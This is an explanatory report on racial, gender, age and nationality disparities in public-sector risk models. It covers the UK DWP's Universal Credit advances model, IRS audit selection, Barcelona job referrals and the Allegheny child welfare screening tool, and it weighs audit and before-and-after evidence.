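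DWP checks whether a group's referral ratio is consistent with its ratio for correct referrals. It does not expect the referral ratios to equal 1, because it thinks fraud is more common in some kinds of claim than in others. People who reported an illness were referred less often and their referrals were correct less often, which the department counts as a good outcome. It found inconsistencies for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were more frequent but no more accurate, and for people over 44, whose referrals were more frequent and less accurate. It promised to retrain the model to reduce these inconsistencies, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination".

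The consistency test does not measure the risk to honest claimants. If 30% of referrals were correct among people aged 35 to 44, then 17.4% would be correct among those aged 55 to 65 (0.58 × 30%). So 82.6% of the older group's referrals would be wrong, compared with 70% of the younger group's. Since the model also referred the older group 2.80 times as often, it would have wrongly referred them about 3.3 times as often (2.80 × 82.6 / 70). Changing the 30% assumption changes this ratio only modestly, to 2.9 if the figure is 10% and 4.0 if it is 50%.

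Claimants under 25 pass the test because both of their ratios are above 1, as group B did in the invented benefits office. But on the same assumption, the model wrongly referred them 1.5 times as often as people aged 35 to 44.

Claimants aged 66 and over were referred 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, the comparison group. The figure is imprecise because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data, since people that age can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit. If it is accurate, it limits how many people the model can have referred, a number the department keeps secret. Even if the model referred every request from people over 65, it can have referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 (100% / 49.24), and so at most 6% from people aged 55 to 65. The relative gaps are therefore large, but most people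 in every other age group were not referred.

### When a refusal counts as proof

In these figures, a referral is "correct" if an employee refused the payment. If staff wrongly refuse honest non-UK nationals more often than honest British claimants, their mistakes will raise the correct-referral ratio and make the model look more accurate. Hiding the risk rating does not prevent this, because the employee still sees the details of the claim. DWP also notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so if a gang invents claimants aged 60, the fraud will appear in the statistics for people aged 55 to 65.

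The random cases that the department mixes in with the referrals could give better figures because they include requests that the model rated as low risk. With enough of them, the department could estimate the false positive rate for each group. It has used them to report that a referred request is 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random one, but most referrals could still be wrong. If 2% of random requests were fraudulent, for example, only about 6% of referred requests would be.

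DWP relies mainly on human review to protect claimants. Claimants whose requests are refused can also apply again without losing their Universal Credit claim. Among referred requests that staff approved, the median delay was one day. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, or what happened to honest people whose requests staff refused.

### Scrutiny of the British model

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an earlier analysis of the model through a freedom of information request. In late 2024 it accused the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of introducing such tools before it understood the harm they could do. The Stack reported that MPs then asked DWP to share its latest fairness results, "in confidence if necessary". The July 2025 assessment contained much of what they had requested. The transparency record that DWP published that December was less informative,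 because DWP withheld the model's architecture, training data and frequency of use.

The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens covered by the Brexit agreements, looked into the model after hearing concerns about nationality. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), concludes that the model does not put these citizens at increased risk of disadvantage. The authority relied partly on classified information, which satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

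Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the department's figures. A model that doesn't use nationality can still refer non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, just as the American hospital score disadvantaged Black patients without using race. European citizens may have fared better than other non-UK nationals, but the published figures combine the two groups.

The department also defends the model as a way to save money. In December 2025 it told MPs that estimated fraud in advances was £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The ranges overlap, so they do not establish that fraud fell. The department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee again on 10 July 2026 about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September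 (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the rates were for each protected group. The minister gave no rates and replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply does not reveal the existence of the advances model, which sends payment requests to an employee for review. The department evidently does not count that review as a fraud investigation.

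The department may soon use machine learning more widely. It runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing claimants are getting the right amount of Universal Credit. In December 2024 a minister said the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose these cases, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to choose them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage. A mistake in these reviews could cost someone a regular income, not just an advance.

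### How researchers estimated race in tax records

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimated race for 148 million tax returns from 2014 to find out whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts from the odds that a random American is Black and multiplies them by how much more common each of these three details is among Black people than among others:

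odds(Black | details) = odds(Black) × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

If 12% of people are Black, the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.14. Suppose the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname is 1.5 times as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds by 2, 1.5 and 4 raises them to 1.64, a probability of 62%. The method assumes that the three details are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true.

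The simplest way to use these probabilities is to count this taxpayer as 0.62 of a Black person and 0.38 of a non-Black person, but this tends to understate any gap between the two groups. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% probability of being Black, and 60 of them are Black and 40 are not. The IRS audits six of the Black people (10%) and one of the others (2.5%). The method assigns 4.2 of the seven audits to Black people and 2.8 to the others, which gives both groups an audit rate of 7%.

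A second method fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability that a taxpayer is Black. This can exaggerate the racial gap. If people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer, and the IRS audits poorer people more, some of the effect of poverty will appear to be an effect of race.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if certain conditions hold. To check this, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, in which most people state their race. The conditions held for taxpayers as a whole, and roughly similar results from six other states make it less likely that North Carolina is a special case.

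### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. The IRS audited only about one return in 190, so the gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes and pays them cash if the credit exceeds their tax. Black people claim the credit more often, but this explained only part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

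About two-thirds of these audits took place before the IRS paid the refund, so families had to wait for the money. An automated program that did not use race as an input chose about three-quarters of the audited claimants.

To find the cause, the researchers used almost 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Random selection avoids the problem of selective labels because it includes people whom the IRS's software would never have picked. The researchers ranked the EITC claimants in this sample in several ways and calculated whom the IRS would have audited under each ranking, keeping the total number of audits the same.

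| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of tax, from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of tax, from any source | 0.74% | 1.63% |

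The program was meant to find people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to. When the researchers gave their own model this target, it produced almost the same gap as the real audits. The gap reversed when they changed the target to all unpaid tax.

Targeting overclaimed credits finds different mistakes from targeting unpaid tax. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and Black claimants made this mistake more often than others (27% against 16%). The rules suit married parents better, because someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child usually cannot claim that child. Most of the largest unpaid tax bills belonged to people who had hidden business income, few of whom were Black.

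As with the hospital score, the disparity came largely from the outcome the IRS chose to predict. The hospital used spending as a substitute for illness, but the IRS actually wanted to recover overclaimed credits, so its choice is harder to call a technical error. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress did not require the IRS to put these credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

Targeting all unpaid tax would also find more money per audit, but the audits would be harder. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. By the researchers' figures, the new target would raise the average cost of an audit by roughly $300 and the average amount found by about $4,200. The IRS has a limited number of skilled auditors, so it would probably have to do fewer audits at first. The model would also select other claimants nearly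 four times as often as Black claimants, so audit rates would still be unequal.

The target does not explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed the most, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.0. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who can claim a child, and certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often leave out the father.

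Unanswered letters may add to the problem. The IRS does most of these audits by post and usually disallows the credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply. In a report for Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted IRS research showing that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it could select people who tend not to answer letters rather than people who have broken the rules. This resembles DWP's practice of counting a refusal as a correct referral.

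### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, IRS (2023), the IRS commissioner said the agency had changed how its scoring used information about where children live. The commissioner also announced trials of two new ways to select EITC cases and promised to publish the results. A year later, U.S. Treasury (2024) reported that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one stream and now picked the most productive cases as they came in, because people who file early in the tax season differ from those who file late.

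The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits in the 2024 financial year, but fewer audits do not necessarily make selection more equal. If the IRS had halved the 2014 audit rates of 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, it would still have audited Black claimants 2.9 times as often.

Nobody yet knows whether the new selection methods work better. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in August 2025 that the IRS had no results from its changes and had not set goals for measuring their success (TIGTA 2025). The same report covers the trials and the cut in audits.

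### Five years of job referrals in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, helps employers fill vacancies. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, then choose whom to shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

Overall, men and women seemed about equally likely to be hired. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for particular kinds of job were less equal.

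| Candidates shortlisted | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Jobs paying more than €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Women were at a disadvantage in the better-paid and full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because staff decide which vacancies to match them with. But the data don't include candidates' skills or experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women.

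The analysis also could not separate the platform's effect from the staff's. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when staff used these filters or which keywords they typed. The company did not disclose how its software ranks people. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may never have registered, staff or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the dataset.

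The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving every rate would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved. An audit of 2017 or 2022 alone would have given a misleading picture of the agency.

### Austria's model for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service built a model that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. Its inputs included gender and care obligations, as Galdón-Clavell notes. The agency planned to give the middle group the most support because it believed that people with good chances needed less help and people with poor chances would gain less from it. Critics objected because the published formula lowered women's scores because of their gender.

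Achterhold and colleagues re-examined the model in 2025 using data on young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it would have put more than 30% of them in the wrong group. It also tended to overrate young women's chances, wrongly placing them in the top group, where they would have received less support. A negative weight for women therefore does not show whether a model underrates or overrates them, because other features can raise their scores.

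The result may not hold for older women or mothers, because a sample of young people represents them poorly. In most of their attempts, the researchers made the model fairer without making it less accurate.

### Missing data on protected traits

Agencies often cannot test for discrimination because they have not recorded the personal characteristics they would need. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have answered, and too few of the claimants the model rated as high risk had done so. The department could therefore examine only age out of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act. It had figures for nationality and reported illness, but warned that these are not substitutes for data on race or disability.

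It also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is misleading because the Act's definition of race includes nationality. The figure of 2.27 for non-UK nationals could therefore matter in a claim of indirect race discrimination, though the department could still try to justify it.

Leaving out people who do not answer demographic questions can create a gap or hide one. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and an agency shortlists 100 of each. If 300 of the women who were not shortlisted left the gender question blank and all the men answered it, the recorded shortlisting rates would be 14% for women and 10% for men. In Barcelona, 24% of the records had no gender and 14.5% had no country of origin.

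Disparities are also hard to measure in small groups. The Barcelona data include only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, of which ten (about 3.5%) reached a shortlist, compared with 11.9% for men. The paper reports that 0.077% of 242 non-EU candidates were put forward to employers. This is impossible, because even one candidate would be about 0.4% of the group, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

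Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods worked with IRS data because the researchers had millions of tax returns and could check their estimates against voter records, but the same method cannot show whether someone is disabled or gay.

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose which grant recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile assigned higher risk scores to students who were young, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. DUO had no data on students' migration background, but the national statistics office did, and it could supply totals for each group without disclosing any individual's background. The totals showed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often. The government apologised in March 2024 and later set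 aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

The Netherlands could do this because its population register shows which countries people and their parents were born in. Britain has no such register, so DWP would have to link its records to the census or persuade more claimants to answer its questions.

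## Child welfare screening: design audits against before-and-after studies

Researchers have audited the design of Allegheny County's child welfare score, observed staff using it, and compared the county's decisions before and after its introduction. Auditors found design choices that widened the racial gap in who gets a high score, but a 2026 study found that the racial gap in the county's decisions narrowed after staff began using the tool.

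### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of abuse that reaches its hotline. Most reports, however, concern neglect, such as poor physical care or a parent's drug use, and staff choose which of these to investigate. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Investigators visit the home, and in severe cases a court may order the child into foster care. Over half of the reports involve a Black child, although 13.5% of the county's residents are Black.

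Since August 2016 screeners have also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on neglect reports. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the tool uses linked county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier reports, court cases and time in jail. The tool predicts the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will remove the child from home within two years. Race is not an input. Screeners could already look up most of the information it uses, but they had little guidance on how to weigh it and usually didn't learn what happened to the families they had assessed.

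The tool converts each child's predicted risk into a score from 1 to 20, and screeners see only the highest score in the household. Each score covers 5% of the children in an older set of reports, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for risk. Even so, courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20.

If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report that supervisors overrode an early form of this rule for 21% of the children it covered. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least 7 years old, the tool recommends against investigating, and staff can disregard that advice more easily. All other reports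 get a number and no recommendation. Investigators never see the score, so it should not directly influence whether they seek a removal.

### The dispute over public records

Eubanks objects that the county's data cover families who use public services much better than families who pay for private care. Six of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors interviewed by Cheng and colleagues agreed with her. They said that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they had little.

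The county replied in a published response that receiving benefits such as food stamps does not necessarily raise a family's score. For 45% of families, it was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. This answers the charge that the tool always counts benefits against people, but it does not answer most of Eubanks's objection. As one supervisor pointed out, families on benefits may also have public mental health or criminal records that raise their scores.

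Eubanks also feared that the county might one day let the tool make decisions by itself, perhaps to save money. Its managers say the tool never does this.

### What the design auditors changed

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), written with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examines the tool's design. The county gave the auditors the weights of several versions of the model, about 800 variables on reports from 2010 to 2014, and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors retrained the model without some of the variables and compared the results.

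The auditors first examined the rule that gives a household the highest score of any child in it. In their example, someone reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the family counts as high risk because a fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18. When children were scored individually, Black and non-Black families were spread fairly evenly across most of the scale. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

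Taking the maximum raises the scores of larger families. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of n children would do so would be

1 − 0.85ⁿ

which is 28% for two children and 39% for three. The real increase must be smaller, because siblings share most of their family's history. Nor does family size account for the racial gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The county does have a reason to consider every child, because its staff must assess all the children named in a report, as they did before the tool existed. But it could show screeners each child's score instead of one label.

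Some of the tool's features never expire. They record whether anyone in the household has ever been in a particular system, however long ago.

| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| In the juvenile probation system | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Removing these permanent markers hardly changed how well the model ranked children by risk, with its AUC falling from 0.739 to 0.737. Among reports that listed five or more people, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the markers would have narrowed this racial gap modestly, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

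The version the auditors studied also used three features from public behavioural health records, which can reveal conditions that count as disabilities under American law. The auditors found several pairs of people whose data were identical except that the alleged perpetrator in one case had such a record. The case with the record scored up to three points higher. Three points would be enough to lift a family from 15 to 18 and trigger the default investigation, though a handful of matched pairs cannot show how often this happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the tool's creators have suggested that greater accuracy might justify using such information. The audit weakens that defence, because a model retrained without the records had almost the same AUC.

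The AUC is a limited test of this argument because it summarises the ranking of all children, and two models with nearly the same AUC can rank different families at the top. Before dropping the records, the county would need to know how many of the children who were later removed scored 18 or more under each model. The auditors asked the county for comments twice but had received none when the audit appeared.

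### Staff against the tool alone

Cheng and colleagues simulated the outcome Eubanks feared. Using neglect reports from August 2016 to May 2018, they compared what staff had actually decided with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a tool score of 15 or more.

| Share of children referred | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Of all children, those whom staff took off the tool's list | 22.3% | 17.6% |
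| Of all children, those whom staff added to it | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Staff investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when staff made the decisions. (The 19.5% comes from the paper's totals, which don't match the 29.5% given in its text.) The cut-off of 15 gives nearly the largest gap of all the cut-offs the researchers tried, but staff decisions were less unequal than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

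Most of the staff said they did not aim for racial balance. They considered the allegation itself, which they thought the tool left out, and discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's past contact with public agencies. In one case the researchers watched, a teenager's family scored 20, but the screener saw no use in investigating because the teenager was already in custody. Some screeners also allowed for the possibility that people report Black families too readily.

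These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, when staff were using a later version of the tool than the one the figures are based on. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better, since children in one group may be in more danger. The tool predicted the outcomes it had been trained on better than staff did, but staff were partly trying to judge something else, whether a child was in immediate danger.

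For part of the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault caused it to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendations when the score was wrong. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this does not show how staff would respond to a large error.

Staff may also pay little attention to most scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context.

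### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether racial gaps changed once staff had the tool. They used county records from 2010 to 2020 but excluded reports made after September 2019, so that the pandemic would not distort the outcomes of the reports they studied. This left 79,725 neglect reports and 13,925 abuse reports. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child.

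For screening decisions, they used a difference-in-differences comparison:

change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards, the investigation rate was about 4.0 points lower for Black children and about 0.7 points lower for white children, which narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar allegations and the same risk score, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. The researchers calculated the scores for earlier years retrospectively.

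The tool caused this change only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and other things were changing in those years. Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse in 2014 and required more people to report it, and the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation and who made it, and found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016. The gap fell most among reports scoring 18 or more, by 6.0 points, or 65%. Any other explanation would have to account for this pattern, so the default investigation is a likely cause. The overall gap later widened somewhat, but the change among high-scoring families lasted.

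For removals within three months, the researchers could use abuse reports as a control group, because the county investigates all of them with or without the tool. A general change in how caseworkers treat Black families should affect abuse and neglect reports alike. To estimate the tool's effect, the researchers subtracted the change in the racial gap for abuse reports from the change for neglect reports. By this estimate, the tool narrowed the racial gap in removals by 1.7 percentage points, 48% of the earlier 3.5-point gap.

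This estimate assumes that the gaps for the two kinds of report would otherwise have moved in parallel. It is also imprecise, partly because the county's data lacked abuse reports from before 2015. The 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to no change. The simpler comparison, without abuse reports, gives a more precise estimate of a 1.9-point fall, but other changes at the agency could have contributed to it.

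A narrower gap does not mean that the county intervened with fewer Black families and treated white families as before. The table shows the share of all neglect reports that ended in each kind of possible mistake.

| Outcome | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but child removed within 6 months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no child removed within 6 months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
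| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Missed removals fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. This suggests that the tool led staff to investigate more high-risk white families, so part of the narrowing may come from finding white children whom staff used to overlook. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that decisions improved for both groups. Their evidence is strongest for low and middle scores. Among the highest scores, the share of reports investigated without a removal went up, as expected when staff investigate by default. Some of these families may have received useful help, but others had an intrusive visit with no benefit.

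It is less clear whether the tool increased the number of investigations. Cheng and colleagues counted children instead of reports and used only January 2015 to July 2016 as their comparison period. They found that the investigation rate rose from 52.5% to 61.8% for Black children and from 41.2% to 52.8% for white children. The gap narrowed in both papers, but in theirs both groups also faced more investigations.

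Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the 2026 study with one co-author, helped to build the tool. They disclose that the county hired them to do so, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data consultancy. Readers can inspect the study's methods and assumptions, and other researchers can apply to the county for the data. An earlier evaluation, which the county commissioned from two other researchers, also found a smaller racial gap in screening. But Cheng and colleagues report that this evaluation suggested the gap in accuracy may have grown.

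### Randomised trials in other counties

A randomised trial does not depend on assumptions about how outcomes would otherwise have changed over time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a risk score for about half of the families, chosen at random, from a tool built by some of the same developers. The score also ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, but the tool left out disability as well as race, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

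Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which depend less on the agency's own decisions than removals do. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (P = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with mistreatment was also slightly lower for these children (P = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the teams seem to have chosen better which cases to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score let them focus on recent changes in a family.

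These figures are weaker than the ones the researchers first reported. In August 2025 Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injury admissions and said the tool had reduced harm most for disadvantaged groups. In the current version, the estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income are still 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. They looked highly significant in an earlier test because of an error in how the statistical software handled the analysis.

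The trial's evidence on race is even weaker. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. That gap largely disappeared when teams had the tool, but the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors used a risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see the score, the children with the highest scores received more services and were placed in foster care more often, and later reports of mistreatment fell. Some of that fall might be because fewer of these children were living at home. Baron and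 colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps, a weaker result than finding that it narrowed them.

### Why the Allegheny findings can all be true

The Allegheny studies measure the tool against different alternatives.

| Study | Comparison | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU | The model as built, against one without permanent markers | 17.4 points against 15.6, in reports listing five or more people |
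| Cheng and colleagues | The tool alone, against staff using it | 20 points against 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff before the tool, against staff using it | 10.9 points against 7.6 |

A county can improve on its old practice and still overlook a fairer design. The tool's own recommendations can also be more unequal than the decisions staff make with its help. The before-and-after study would be the most relevant evidence if Allegheny were considering abolishing the tool. It would be of little use in judging a plan to cut the number of screeners, for which the figures on the tool alone are a better guide.

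The high-risk default can look fair or unfair depending on which households a study compares. Suppose staff investigate 80% of high-risk households whatever their race. Households with equally high scores would then be treated equally, which is an improvement if staff used to investigate the Black ones more often. But since 33% of Black households and 20% of others are high risk, about 26% of all Black households and 16% of all others would face an investigation by this route. Whether that difference is justified depends on whether the scores reflect danger to children or merely their families' contact with public agencies.

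Nobody has tested a redesigned version of the tool with real screeners. Removing the permanent markers might narrow the gap further in practice, or staff might already be making most of that correction.

### What a removal label misses

Most of the Allegheny evidence relies on removals as the label, both for training the tool and for judging its mistakes. An audit of a national system in South America shows what this label can leave out. The auditing organisation Eticas carried out the audit in 2019 and 2020, but the institutions that commissioned its report never published it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) disclosed the findings in July without naming the country.

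The system scores 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables, and suggests alerts for those in the top 5%. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, though officials describe the score as a child's risk of vulnerability. Its developers considered five possible outcomes and chose this one because they could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The model learns to find children who resemble the agency's past cases, so it is likely to give low scores to the kinds of children the agency has always missed.

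The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, which sounds excellent. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated from their families, and a model can earn a high AUC largely by ranking the many children who were never at risk below the few who were. At the threshold for alerts, it caught 73% of the children who were later separated. For every 100,000 children, these figures imply:

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
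|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of alerts would concern a child who was later separated. Many of the other flagged children may still need help, but the label does not identify which ones. A caseworker who trusted the 0.94 figure might also dismiss a child without an alert, although the model misses more than a quarter of the children it was built to find.

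The auditors found that the model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. This may mean that migrant children in danger go unnoticed, because many lack the identity number that links their records. The model predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for others, even though the developers had left out indigenous status. It used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. It scored 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information on their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from the training data.

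Other researchers cannot check these results because the full report is unpublished, and Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that audits are needed. But the central criticism also applies to Allegheny. If the county doesn't investigate a neglected child's case and doesn't later remove the child from home, Rittenhouse and colleagues' method counts the decision not to investigate as correct. The hospital records in the Colorado trial can identify some of these children, but only those treated for injuries or illnesses.

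### The tool's status and the federal response

Allegheny County was still using the tool when Rittenhouse and colleagues finished their paper in May 2026. They call the tool's third version the most recent, but it is unclear which model they mean. They date it to July 2019, whereas the ACLU uses the same name for a model that replaced the one in use in July 2021. The difference matters because the ACLU reports that the model it calls the third version includes features based on diagnoses of behavioural and mental health disorders.

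Elsewhere, Los Angeles County and Douglas County in Colorado adopted tools from largely the same developers. Oregon stopped using an algorithm over concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's social services department abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason.

The federal government has also sent mixed signals about these tools. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* repeats reports that Justice Department lawyers were considering whether the Allegheny tool, the best-known example, discriminates against disabled people. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome. Meanwhile, the Administration for Children and Families, part of the federal health department, published an issue brief in 2026 on the "opportunities" that predictive risk modelling offers for child safety, according to the think tank FREOPP.
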